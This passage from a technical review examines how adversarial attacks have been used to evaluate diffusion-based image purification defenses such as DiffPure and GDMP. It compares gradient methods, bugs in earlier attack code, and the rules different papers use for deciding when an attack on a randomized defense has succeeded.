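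The problem is that AutoAttack stops improving a perturbation as soon as the image is misclassified. This works against a deterministic classifier, which will always mislabel the same image, but a purifier's answer can change from draw to draw. Suppose an altered image is misclassified on 30% of draws. AutoAttack may hit one of those draws early and stop. When the evaluators test the image again with fresh noise, it has a 70% chance of being classified correctly. Plain PGD avoids this problem because it keeps raising the loss for all its steps. Liu and colleagues found a similar fault in how AutoAttack selects its final image from several candidates, which it does using a single draw. Repeating the draws at that point lowered measured accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

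Croce and Hein had concluded in 2020 that AutoAttack suits randomized defenses if it averages gradients over several draws, although they made an exception for FAB, one of its four attacks. Averaging improves the direction of each step but does not prevent an attack from stopping too early.

### DiffAttack

Kang and colleagues built their attack inside the AutoAttack framework, with 100 steps and 20 draws, but kept optimizing images that the classifier had already mislabelled. They also removed the need for a surrogate.

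Their segment-wise method first runs the purifier forward, storing only the image after each step. Then, starting from the last step, it reruns the network on the image stored before that step, multiplies the running gradient by the step's derivative, and frees the memory before moving to the previous step. The gradient is exact as long as each rerun uses the same random noise as the original pass. Memory use grew slowly with the number of steps, from 2.8 gigabytes for five to 3.9 for 1,000, and at 20 steps the method was about as fast as ordinary backpropagation. Researchers had long used the same idea to save memory when training large networks. Storing the intermediate images also avoids the solver errors of the adjoint method.

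The other new component is an extra loss, meant to counter vanishing gradients. The attacker maximizes

L = L_cls + λ · L_dev

where L_cls is the usual classification loss and λ a weight. L_dev compares two images at the same noise level: x_t, from the stage when the purifier adds noise, and x′_t, from the stage when it removes noise. It averages the distance between them over a sample of timesteps. Raising L_dev drives the reconstruction off course at many points along the chain, so part of the gradient has a much shorter way to travel.

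A theorem in *DiffAttack* links this loss to errors in the diffusion model's score. It bounds the total variation distance between the distributions of x_t and x′_t, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, by a sum of terms. One of them grows with the score error, so a large distance is supposed to imply a large error. Another term is

√(2 − 2·exp(−‖δ‖² / (8(1−α_t))))

For a full-budget perturbation on CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, this term alone is about 1.41. The bound then holds regardless of the score's accuracy, and the theorem provides no information about the attacks used in the paper's experiments.

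The experiments provide some support for the extra loss. DiffPure's accuracy was 46.88% with λ = 1, compared with 54.69% for λ = 0.1 and 53.12% for λ = 10. But Kang and colleagues report no result for λ = 0, so the effect of the loss is hard to separate from the effect of the better gradients, and the question was tested again later. Lee and Kim had lowered accuracy to 46.84% with approximate gradients and no extra loss.

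### Where the two evaluations disagree

Kang and colleagues do not mention the earlier evaluation, so neither paper discusses how the two evaluations differ. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy in the settings that both papers tested. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5.

| Setting | Nie and colleagues (%) | Lee and Kim (%) | Kang and colleagues (%) |
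|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64 | 46.84 | 46.88 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29 | 51.13 | 45.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, WideResNet-28-10 | 78.58 | 79.45 | 64.06 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, WideResNet-70-16 | 80.60 | 82.97 | 70.31 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ResNet-50 | 40.93 | 38.71 | 28.13 |

The figures agree closely only in the first row. On the ℓ2 budget, PGD with surrogate gradients was no stronger than the original attack of 2022, while DiffAttack lowered accuracy by another 13 to 15 points. On ImageNet, where Lee and Kim ran only 20 PGD steps, the gap is more than ten points. Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lower figure in each row is the better estimate. Lee and Kim's advice to prefer PGD with surrogate gradients over AutoAttack with adjoint gradients was sound for the ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, but it did not give evaluators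 a reliable test elsewhere.

The DiffAttack scores are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Kang and colleagues describe a test set of 512 images, yet every DiffAttack score in the table is a whole multiple of 1/64. That would be an unlikely coincidence with 512 images, which suggests that some tests used far fewer. With 64 images, the standard error would be about six percentage points. Taken at face value, the scores put adversarial training ahead in all six comparisons in which DiffPure had led or tied in 2022, though the margin on ImageNet with the DeiT-S classifier is under three points.

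DiffAttack also worked on purifiers that use the original step-by-step sampler, DDPM. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 75.00% under BPDA to 54.69%.

### The gradual noise schedule

Lee and Kim also proposed a stronger purifier. They had noticed that several rounds of purification raise robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy somewhat, and that adding little noise in the first rounds helps. Their gradual schedule for CIFAR-10 has eight rounds. The first four add noise up to step 30, the next two up to step 50 and the last two up to step 125. Each round removes its noise one step at a time, and the defense combines the classifier's outputs from ten complete runs. This takes 4,700 network calls per image, compared with 100 for DiffPure.

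The table compares the schedule with DiffPure and with the best adversarially trained model that Lee and Kim list for each test. For CIFAR-10, it includes only WideResNet-28-10 models. Where Lee and Kim ran both PGD and AutoAttack, it shows the lower accuracy. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Test | Adversarial training (%) | DiffPure (%) | Gradual schedule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
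| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 63.38 | 46.84 | 55.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 78.80 | 79.45 | 83.59 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 39.11 | 38.71 | 42.15 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 60.90 | 34.30 | 49.65 |

The schedule improved on DiffPure in every test and kept about the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 90.16%. It stayed well behind adversarial training under the ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Lee and Kim conclude that purification trails adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in general, but they compare the two using PGD scores. AutoAttack is the stronger test of a deterministic classifier, and if each defense is scored under the attack that lowers its accuracy most, their schedule beats adversarial training under the ℓ2 budget.

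That lead deserves little confidence. The schedule takes 470 denoising steps per run, and the strongest of the six surrogates that Lee and Kim used to attack it takes seven. A 20-step surrogate was no more effective, which is mildly reassuring, but all six used the same PGD attack that had overestimated DiffPure's ℓ2 accuracy by about 15 points. Kang and colleagues did not test the schedule.

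## Exact gradients and repeated attempts, 2024 to 2026

The attacks of 2023 brought DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 down to about 47%, but later researchers doubted that the attacks' gradients were exact. Three evaluations published between 2024 and 2026 tried to compute them more accurately. Their headline accuracies for the same defense and budget range from 17% to 43%. Most of that range comes from how the evaluators decide whether an attack on a randomized defense has succeeded, and only a small part comes from better gradients.

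### Gradient checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing is essentially the technique that Kang and colleagues described for DiffAttack. The program stores only the image after each denoising step and the step's random noise, then reruns the steps one at a time from last to first. Rerunning the step that turns x_t into x_{t−1} lets it apply the chain rule to the attacker's loss L:

∂L/∂x_t = (∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t)ᵀ · ∂L/∂x_{t−1}

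The matrix of derivatives in the formula would be enormous, so the program never builds it. It multiplies each value of x_{t−1} by the matching value of the gradient it has already computed, adds up the products, and differentiates that single number with respect to x_t.

Checkpointing saves memory but takes more time, because every step has to run twice. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) measured both effects on an energy-based purifier. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps. Checkpointing still worked at 1,500 steps, but took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation for the same number of steps.

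Du and colleagues also report that the DiffAttack code falls back on the adjoint method when it attacks DiffPure. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report the same in *DiffBreak*. If they are right, DiffAttack's 46.88% for DiffPure did not come from exact gradients.

### Faults in earlier attack code

Checkpointing gives the right gradient only if each rerun reproduces the original step. Kassis and colleagues inspected earlier attack code and list five faults:

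- Too few draws per gradient. Earlier attacks averaged 10 to 20 draws. Kassis and colleagues computed the averaged gradient 20 times for one image and found that the 20 results kept getting closer together until each averaged about 64 draws.
- Rounding of the time variable. A standard software library for stochastic differential equations converts the time to another number format, so a program that overlooks this reruns each step at a slightly wrong time. The errors accumulate. At t* = 0.1 the error in the gradient was as large as the gradient itself.
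- Fresh noise in the rerun. This hardly matters for DiffPure, which simply adds the noise, so that it drops out of the derivative. It can matter for purifiers whose guidance depends on the noise.
- Missing guidance gradients. In GDMP, the input affects the result through the guidance as well as through the noisy image. Earlier programs ignored the guidance. With GDMP's usual 36 steps, the resulting error was more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient.
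- Mismatched step sizes. The code for DiffHammer, an attack published in 2024, runs the purifier with one step size and computes gradients as if the steps had been twice as long. The error was again about as large as the gradient.

Kassis and colleagues measured each error on a single CIFAR-10 image, and they only suspect that earlier programs share the rounding fault. Their attack results are better evidence. Liu and colleagues had also used checkpointing, and reported 56.25% accuracy for DiffPure and 40.97% for GDMP when any misclassification among 20 draws counted as a success for the attacker. Kassis and colleagues applied the same rule with corrected gradients and measured 30.86% and 10.55%.

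Lee and Kim's surrogate gradients, which pass through a shortened purifier, come much closer to the exact ones, so a consistent approximation is evidently better for attacks than an exact method with bugs in it. Against a version of DiffPure that votes over ten draws, AutoAttack left 43.75% accuracy with surrogate gradients and 39.45% with exact ones, a difference of 11 images out of 256.

### What counts as a successful attack

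Because a purifier is random, the classifier has some probability of mislabeling a given adversarial image each time the purifier runs. Evaluators have turned that probability into an accuracy in several ways. The oldest method purifies each finished adversarial image once and counts the correct labels. Worst-of-N accuracy counts an image as broken if any of N purifier runs leads to a wrong label. Majority-vote accuracy assumes the defender runs the purifier N times and answers with the most common label.

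If each draw errs with probability p = 0.1, an attack that needs at least one error in ten draws has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of success. An attack that needs six or more errors, enough to outvote the correct label, has a chance of about 0.015%. The table gives the chance of a successful attack for other values of p.

| Error probability per draw | At least one error in ten | Six or more errors in ten |
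|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.015% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 38% |
| 0.7 | over 99.99% | 85% |

As N grows, worst-of-N accuracy approaches the share of images that are never misclassified, and majority-vote accuracy approaches the share for which the correct label is still the most common. All these rules give the same result for a deterministic classifier, so the problem did not arise in most earlier work on adversarial images.

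### DiffHammer and the resubmission argument

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues for worst-of-N accuracy with the example of an attacker who needs to get past a login check only once. If the system allows M attempts, the attacker can submit the same altered image M times, and it may succeed on a later attempt because the purifier's noise differs each time. The defense withstands all M attempts with probability (1 − p)^M, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

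Testing each image with a single draw gives a poor estimate of its robustness to repeated attempts. An image that fails each draw with probability p = 0.1 survives one draw 90% of the time but survives ten only 35% of the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of (1 − p)^M, the probability of surviving M attempts, requires at least M draws, because the expression is a polynomial of degree M in p. With fewer draws, substituting the observed error rate for p overestimates robustness on average. In their tests of DiffPure, 46.3% of images failed on some draws and survived others, and using a single draw per image overstated robustness to ten attempts by 17.9 percentage points.

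DiffHammer also changes the attack itself. EOT relies on finding one perturbation that fools most draws. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that the draws often need different perturbations, so their gradients partly cancel when averaged. At each step, their attack estimates which draws a single perturbation could fool together and gives those draws more weight. To save time, it computes the gradient through the classifier for all ten draws, which takes little compute, but sends the combined result back through only one representative run of the purifier.

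The CIFAR-10 tests used a WideResNet-70-16 classifier and 512 images, and the ImageNette tests used 256 images from ten easy ImageNet classes. The average is the share of all draws that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Purifier and ℓ∞ budget | No attack, average (%) | No attack, worst of ten (%) | DiffHammer, average (%) | DiffHammer, worst of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 90.98 | 76.56 | 42.54 | 22.66 |
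| GDMP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.26 | 83.79 | 41.64 | 27.54 |
| DiffPure, ImageNette, 4/255 | 97.03 | 95.31 | 38.36 | 31.25 |
| GDMP, ImageNette, 4/255 | 97.11 | 94.53 | 33.98 | 28.91 |

With no attacker, DiffPure mislabels almost a quarter of CIFAR-10 images at least once in ten draws. The proper baseline for the 22.66% in the last column is therefore the 76.56% in the second, and the attack still accounts for most of the lost accuracy. On ImageNette the purifiers' results vary less from draw to draw, and the choice of rule changes the result by only five to seven points.

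PGD with EOT left DiffPure with an average accuracy of 52.73% on CIFAR-10, ten points more than DiffHammer did. The mismatched step sizes make this comparison less informative. According to Kassis and colleagues, the code also runs the purifier with steps ten times as long as those in the original DiffPure, so the tested defense differed slightly from the usual one.

Wang, Fu and colleagues also put purifiers in front of adversarially trained classifiers. In most cases this reduced robust accuracy, as Lee and Kim had found. One classifier had a robust accuracy of 60.0% on its own, but with DiffPure in front, its average accuracy was about 52% to 54%, depending on the attack, and its worst-of-ten accuracy was about 35%. An attacker who can retry therefore benefits considerably from the purifier's randomness.

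### DiffBreak's results under each rule

Kassis and colleagues accept the resubmission argument and extend it. A login page can block a user after ten attempts, but a spam filter can't stop a sender from trying indefinitely. They conclude that no defense should rely on a single purification and propose majority voting instead.

They ran AutoAttack's ℓ∞ attack with corrected gradients for up to 100 steps, stopping on each image as soon as the attack succeeded. They used ten draws for each CIFAR-10 image and eight for each ImageNet image.

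| Purifier and classifier | No attack, majority vote (%) | Under attack, worst of N (%) | Under attack, majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | 91.02 | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| ImageNet, DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02 | 12.11 | 29.69 |
| ImageNet, DiffPure, DeiT-S | 77.34 | 21.09 | 32.81 |
| ImageNet, GDMP, DeiT-S | 75.00 | 20.70 | 32.83 |

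Each test used 256 images, which gives a standard error of about three points for accuracies near 40%. Kassis and colleagues compare their worst-of-N results with a clean accuracy from a single draw, which is 89.06% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The apparent fall from 89.06% to 17.19% therefore includes errors that would have occurred without an attack.

Voting over 128 draws instead of using a single draw raised DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35.16% to 47.72%, and GDMP's from 8.59% to 32.81%. Accuracy rose even though the attack on the 128-draw version also averaged its gradients over 128 draws, which gave it better information. DiffPure's worst-of-N accuracy barely changed, from 17.19% with 10 draws to 17.58% with 128, so about one image in six is apparently classified correctly on every draw.

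With corrected gradients, attacks designed for purifiers lost most of their advantage. Under majority voting against DiffPure, DiffAttack matched the standard attack and DiffHammer broke three more images. Against GDMP, DiffHammer did worse than the standard attack, leaving accuracy at 25.39% instead of 16.80%. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the specialized attacks' additions are useless or harmful. That fits the voting results but is too strong for worst-of-ten accuracy, where DiffHammer reduced DiffPure to 10.16%, seven points below the standard attack. They attribute the difference to chance, but seven points is 18 of the 256 images, more than chance would usually produce.

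### MimicDiffusion

Missing guidance gradients most weakened the evaluation of MimicDiffusion, a 2024 purifier. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise instead of a noisy version of the input, so the attacker can influence the result only through the guidance. That guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which standard software doesn't compute by default. An evaluation that omits them gives the attacker almost no useful gradient information.

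The MimicDiffusion paper had reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and measured 2.73%, but they used a stricter rule that counts an image as broken if any of 128 draws fails. With a majority vote over the same number of draws, accuracy was 25.78%. This is a much fairer comparison, and most of the remaining 67-point drop must come from the gradients. With WideResNet-70-16, majority voting gave 27.73%, less than either DiffPure or GDMP achieved with 128 draws.

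### The objection to counting the first failure

Du and colleagues published MEFA in May 2026. It also uses exact gradients, but they argue that recent evaluations have made attacks look stronger than they are by recording a success as soon as any draw fails during the attack. That failure may just be due to an unlucky draw. In an example they plot, the attacker's loss was much lower at the first failure than later in the attack, so the perturbation was still weak.

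DiffHammer and DiffBreak both check for success at every attack step, so their worst-of-ten results overstate the risk from ten fresh attempts. Suppose an image fails on 0.5% of draws throughout an attack. An attacker who submits it ten times succeeds about 5% of the time, but an evaluator who makes ten draws at each of 100 steps has a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one failure. Checking a ten-draw vote at every step has a similar effect. If an image fails on 30% of draws, a single vote goes wrong 4.7% of the time, but at least one of 100 votes goes wrong 99% of the time. This may partly explain why DiffPure did better with 128-draw votes than with ten-draw votes, because luck affects a large vote much less.

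MEFA separates the attack from the test by saving the final adversarial image, purifying it 50 more times, and averaging the classifier's scores. Averaging scores differs slightly from voting over labels but serves the same purpose. On 510 CIFAR-10 images with WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure's accuracy was 45.69% with one new purification and 42.75% with 50.

Du and colleagues then applied the same test to older attacks. Accuracy under DiffAttack, previously reported as 46.88%, was 55.49% with one fresh draw and 61.57% with 50. Accuracy under surrogate-gradient attacks was 50.59% with 50 draws. On a much smaller sample, the adjoint method from the original DiffPure paper reduced accuracy from 93.33% to 91.67%.

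Averaging can also raise accuracy, as it did for DiffPure under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, from 70.00% to 77.65%. Extra draws favor the answer that is already more common, and under this weaker attack many images were misclassified on only a minority of draws. The 77.65% is close to the 78.80% that Lee and Kim list for adversarial training. But Du and colleagues used plain PGD, and DiffAttack had lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 64.06% with a single draw.

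### How far the evaluations agree

The disagreement largely disappears once results are grouped by rule. All the figures below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Success rule | Evaluation | Classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw of the finished image | Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | 46.84 |
| One draw of the finished image | Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 48.05 |
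| One draw of the finished image | Du and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 45.69 |
| Average over ten draws | Wang, Fu and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.54 |
| Averaged scores, 50 draws | Du and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 42.75 |
| Majority vote, 10 draws | Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 39.45 |
| Majority vote, 128 draws | Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 47.72 |
| Any error in 20 draws of the finished image | Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 30.86 |
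| Any error in 10 draws, at every step | Wang, Fu and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 22.66 |
| Any error in 10 draws, at every step | Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 17.19 |

With one draw, three groups using different attacks got results within three points of each other. Kassis and colleagues used only ten attack steps for their 48.05%, so a longer attack would probably have lowered it slightly. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a redesigned purifier, reports a similar result of 45.83% for DiffPure under a full-gradient PGD attack with many draws per step. On ImageNet with WideResNet-50-2, robust accuracy was 29.69% with majority voting in DiffBreak and 34% with averaged scores in MEFA. The MEFA figure is based on 100 images, so the difference is well within sampling error.

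DiffPure labels roughly 40% to 48% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the best ℓ∞ attacks so far, whether the prediction uses one random purification or many. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in Lee and Kim's comparison reached 63.38%. Exact gradients changed the estimate for DiffPure very little after 2023, but they greatly changed the estimates for GDMP and MimicDiffusion.

The worst-of-N figures measure robustness against an attacker who can retry freely, so they are the right ones for a spam filter that purifies each message once. But Kassis and colleagues go too far when they call single-draw evaluation statistically invalid. One draw for each of several hundred images gives an unbiased estimate of how often the defense classifies correctly. It can't show whether the errors come from a few images that almost always fail or many that occasionally fail, and retrying helps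 an attacker in the second case.

### Smooth perturbations and a different budget

With majority voting, DiffPure still had some robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Kassis and colleagues suspected that these attacks work poorly against purifiers because they change neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways, a pattern that the purifier's noise easily covers. They therefore adapted a method for removing watermarks from images. It blends each pixel with its neighbours, learning how strongly to blend at each location, and so produces smooth changes across the whole picture.

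The attack replaces the ℓ∞ budget with a limit on LPIPS, which measures how differently a pretrained network responds to two images. Researchers use LPIPS as a stand-in for human judgements of similarity. Kassis and colleagues set the limit at 0.05, which earlier work had used for imperceptible changes. Under majority voting, no combination of purifier and classifier had accuracy above 3.13%. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 2.73% and 3.13% with the two CIFAR-10 classifiers and to zero with all three ImageNet classifiers. GDMP's accuracy was at most 0.39%.

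These results are not comparable with the 39.45% at 8/255, because an LPIPS limit does not cap the change to every pixel value as an ℓ∞ budget does. Kassis and colleagues explain that smooth changes can be larger, but they do not give the ℓ∞ size of their perturbations. The fall to 3.13% could come from the smoothness, a larger budget, or both. Limiting the same smooth attack to 8/255 would separate the two effects.

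The weakness may not be specific to purification. DiffPure kept only 0.78% even with an adversarially trained classifier, so the attack may be stronger than any current defense can withstand. The threshold is also uncertain because Kassis and colleagues support it with earlier studies and sample images instead of a new test with human viewers. They were more careful with StAdv, the attack that shifts pixels. It also defeated every system under majority voting, but they set it aside because it visibly damaged the ImageNet pictures.

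Still, the result counts against Nie and colleagues' claim that DiffPure protects against unanticipated kinds of attack. A real attacker has no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ budget if the picture looks unchanged.

### The cost of an evaluation

Checkpointing solved the memory problem, but computation was still slow. Kassis and colleagues saved time by purifying many copies of an image in parallel. On an A100 card, purifying a CIFAR-10 image took 5.29 seconds for one copy, 6.54 seconds for ten and 26.53 seconds for 128. Voting over ten purified copies therefore adds little time for a defender with such a card. One attack step, including the gradient, took about 17 seconds with ten copies and 53 seconds with 128. Processing the 128 copies one after another would have taken 41 times as long.

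The attack is much slower on ImageNet. Eight draws and their gradients took about 75 seconds, and each attack step used two such batches. An image that survives all 100 steps therefore takes more than four hours on the card, and 256 such images would take about six weeks.

Du and colleagues used smaller graphics cards. Their attack on DiffPure took 18 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 23 minutes for the adjoint method and 4 minutes for surrogate gradients. A full experiment took nine days. Saving the adversarial images lets other researchers test them under another success rule without repeating the attack. For the energy-based purifier, retesting took 27 seconds per image instead of 13 minutes.

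These computing demands explain the small samples. MEFA's ImageNet results use 100 images, and Kassis and colleagues give no error bars because repeated runs would have required too much computation. In one of MEFA's experiments, three trials on the same 60 images gave accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with a single draw. With 50 draws, accuracies ranged only from 55.00% to 58.33%.

### What Theorem 3.1 establishes

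Kassis and colleagues also claim to explain theoretically why purification fails. According to Theorem 3.1 of *DiffBreak*, an attack with exact gradients takes control of the purifier, "modifying the parameters" of the diffusion model until it generates adversarial images. Supporters of purification had argued that an attacker could only try to evade the diffusion model, because it moves any input towards the distribution of natural images.

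The diffusion model's weights stay fixed throughout the attack, and only the network's outputs depend on the input x. Kassis and colleagues write the weights as θ(x), as if they also depended on x, which is wrong if taken literally.

The proof establishes something more modest. Let M_y be the probability that the classifier gives to the true label y, and x̂ the purified image. The attacker wants to lower the average of M_y(x̂) over all the purifier's random choices. Those choices don't depend on x, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

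∇E[M_y(x̂)] = E[∇M_y(x̂)] ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇M_y(x̂_n)

The attacker can therefore estimate the correct direction by backpropagating through N draws and averaging the gradients, with an error that shrinks as N grows. This justifies EOT with exact gradients and shows that a purifier's randomness does not prevent gradient attacks, which work through the purifier as well as the classifier. DiffHammer's tests support the second point, since DiffPure's average accuracy rose by 27 points when Wang, Fu and colleagues left out the purifier's part of the gradient.

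However, the theorem does not limit robustness. It gives the attacker a direction but does not show how far the average can fall within a budget of 8/255. The proof uses no property of diffusion models except smoothness, so it applies equally to randomized smoothing, which still yields certificates for ℓ2 budgets. The evidence that DiffPure is weak comes from the attacks, which still leave it with about 40% accuracy.

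## Where the remaining robustness comes from, and the redesigned purifiers, 2023 to 2026

DiffPure still labels 40% to 48% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the best ℓ∞ attacks, whereas an undefended classifier usually gets almost none right. Researchers explain this remaining robustness in different ways, which suggest different improvements. Designers need better diffusion models if purification works by restoring natural images, but more or better-placed randomness if it works because attackers cannot predict the noise.

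### Restoring the image or hiding the noise

According to Nie and colleagues, the added noise overwhelms the perturbation, and the diffusion model then returns the picture to the distribution of natural images. If so, an attacker should gain little from knowing the exact noise, because the purified picture would still end up close to the original.

Liu and colleagues tested this by revealing the noise to the attacker. They built two versions of DiffPure, one that adds fresh noise at every denoising step and one that adds noise only at the start. Under an ordinary white-box attack with ten noise draws per gradient, they kept 47.27% and 42.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, respectively. The researchers then gave the attacker the random numbers the purifier would use in the test. Knowing the starting noise removed nearly all the robustness of the second version, which has no other randomness. The first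 version kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the noise in the denoising steps.

Liu and colleagues conclude that purifiers mainly use randomness to steer attackers away from the most effective direction and may be poor at removing perturbations. In support, they plot the attacker's loss, which rises steeply when the attacker knows the noise and much more slowly along the averaged gradient. Adversarial training instead flattens the loss in every direction.

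The experiment rules out the strong form of the restoration account: for a given set of random numbers, there are usually small perturbations that survive purification. It does not show that the measured robustness is an illusion. Let A(x + δ, ω) be 1 if the classifier labels the altered image correctly when the purifier draws the noise ω, and 0 otherwise. Then

E_ω[ min_δ A(x + δ, ω) ] ≤ min_δ E_ω[ A(x + δ, ω) ]

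The attacker chooses δ after seeing the noise on the left side, and before seeing it on the right. The left side can be close to zero while the right side is high. Randomized smoothing has the same gap. An attacker who knew the noise could tailor a perturbation to a single noisy copy, but the proof still holds for the majority vote over all possible copies. A defender is entitled to keep fresh random numbers secret, although Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker might learn the seed that generates them.

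The "most effective direction" in their analysis is also best for only one draw of the noise. An attacker who doesn't know the noise needs a perturbation that works on most draws, and Kassis and colleagues proved that averaged gradients point in the right direction for finding one. The attack succeeds less often because such a perturbation is harder to find.

### What purification leaves behind

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, propose a third explanation, that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect perturbations and rarely undo them. To examine this, they add random noise to a clean image, raising or lowering every pixel value by 16/255, and compare the purified result with that of the unaltered image. They repeat this with five noise patterns and average ten purifier runs each time. They then sort the pixel values into three groups:

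- Purified: the output never changes by more than 2/255.
- Smooth: the output always changes by more than that and always in the same direction, even though the added noise was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.
- Sensitive: everything else, which an attacker can presumably still exploit.

The maps show far more smooth locations than purified ones. But they show responses to random noise, which an attacker would not use, and the method has a statistical problem with random purifiers. All five comparisons share one baseline, the average of ten runs on the unaltered image. If a purifier removed every perturbation perfectly but its output varied from run to run, its baseline would be the highest or lowest of six equivalent averages one time in three, and all five differences would then have the same sign. With enough variation, the method would therefore mark nearly a third of this perfect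 purifier's output as smooth and most of the rest as sensitive.

The attack results in the same paper are better evidence. If purifiers leave similar parts of an image open to attack, a perturbation designed for one should often work on others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues optimized perturbations through a purifier with only three denoising steps, using 40 PGD steps and five draws per gradient. They then tested these perturbations on other purifiers that the attack had no access to. The table gives the share of 500 ImageNet-type images that a ResNet-50 mislabelled at 4/255. Every system had labelled these images correctly before the attack.

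| Defense | PGD on the classifier alone (%) | BPDA with EOT (%) | PGD through the three-step purifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 88.8 | 87.6 |
| JPEG compression | 19.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 48.6 | 80.8 |
| DCDefense | 6.0 | 22.6 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 64.0 | 91.2 |

Randomness alone cannot explain these figures. DiffPure stops almost all perturbations optimized without accounting for it, so it does remove or disable something. Yet many perturbations optimized through one purifier also fool another that uses different noise and denoising steps, which is consistent with purifiers sharing weaknesses. Perturbations optimized through a simple blurring filter transfer poorly to DiffPure, fooling it on only 7.4% of images.

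Part of the protection against unaware attacks comes from the fragility of the perturbations. Dai, Wang and colleagues attacked ImageNet images with AutoAttack at 8/255 in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025). Converting the altered images to ordinary RGB values restored the correct label for 38.25% of them, and a smoothing filter restored it for 55.85%. AutoAttack stops once an image is misclassified, so many of its perturbations only just succeed, and almost any later change can undo them. A simple filter would therefore provide some of the robustness measured when a purifier is tested on such images.

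The evidence suggests that diffusion purifiers remove most perturbations not designed to defeat them, and that an attacker who knows about the purifier must find perturbations that work across many noise draws. Neither effect restores the original image.

### Changing the noise

Most redesigns change how much noise the purifier adds, or where. More noise disrupts perturbations better but also destroys more of the image. Kang and colleagues found that adding little noise, as the designers of earlier step-by-step purifiers had preferred, left purifiers vulnerable to DiffAttack. They also found that adding a lot reduced clean accuracy so much that robust accuracy fell too. *LoRID* (2024) repeats the early, low-noise steps several times. According to its analysis, this distorts the image less than one longer run with the same total number of steps. *Purify++* (2023) argues for diffusion models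 that add noise without shrinking the image. On the MNIST digits, such a model was about equally robust at nearly every noise level and outperformed the usual type at its best setting.

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, use a model of this second type and add far more noise. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a standard deviation of 16. On the same scale, DiffPure's t* = 0.1 corresponds to about 0.34, so NADD starts with almost fifty times as much. So much noise would normally destroy the picture, and NADD prevents this by pulling the image back towards the input. GDMP's guidance did the same and brought the perturbation back, which Nguyen and colleagues blame on pulling the image too close. They aim instead for a ring around the input. Each corrected denoising step amounts to

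x ← (1 − w) · x_den + w · (x_in + u)

where x_den is the result of the ordinary denoising step, x_in is the input, u is a vector of random direction with a length between 0.75 and 1, and w is a weight. Once the noise level falls to 0.585, the correction stops and ordinary denoising finishes the job.

The ring probably contributes little. A full-budget perturbation on CIFAR-10 is longer than u, and the random direction of u almost never cancels it, so the target is essentially the attacked image with faint noise. At the published settings w stays close to 0.9, so each correction replaces most of the working image with this target. By the time the corrections end, most of the heavy noise has gone and most of the perturbation is back. The last, uncorrected steps must therefore do most of the purifying. An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues supports this, since robust accuracy fell almost to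 zero when they continued the corrections to the end.

Robust accuracy rose as the starting noise increased, up to a standard deviation of 16. Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that the noise misleads attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation.

A theorem in *NADD* is meant to show that purified images land inside the ring, but its lower bound does not apply to the experiments. The bound requires the inner radius to be below 1/(2√(2π)N), where N is the number of steps. For 38 steps the limit is about 0.005, but the experiments use 0.75. Even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only about a 0.5% probability that the image lies beyond the inner edge.

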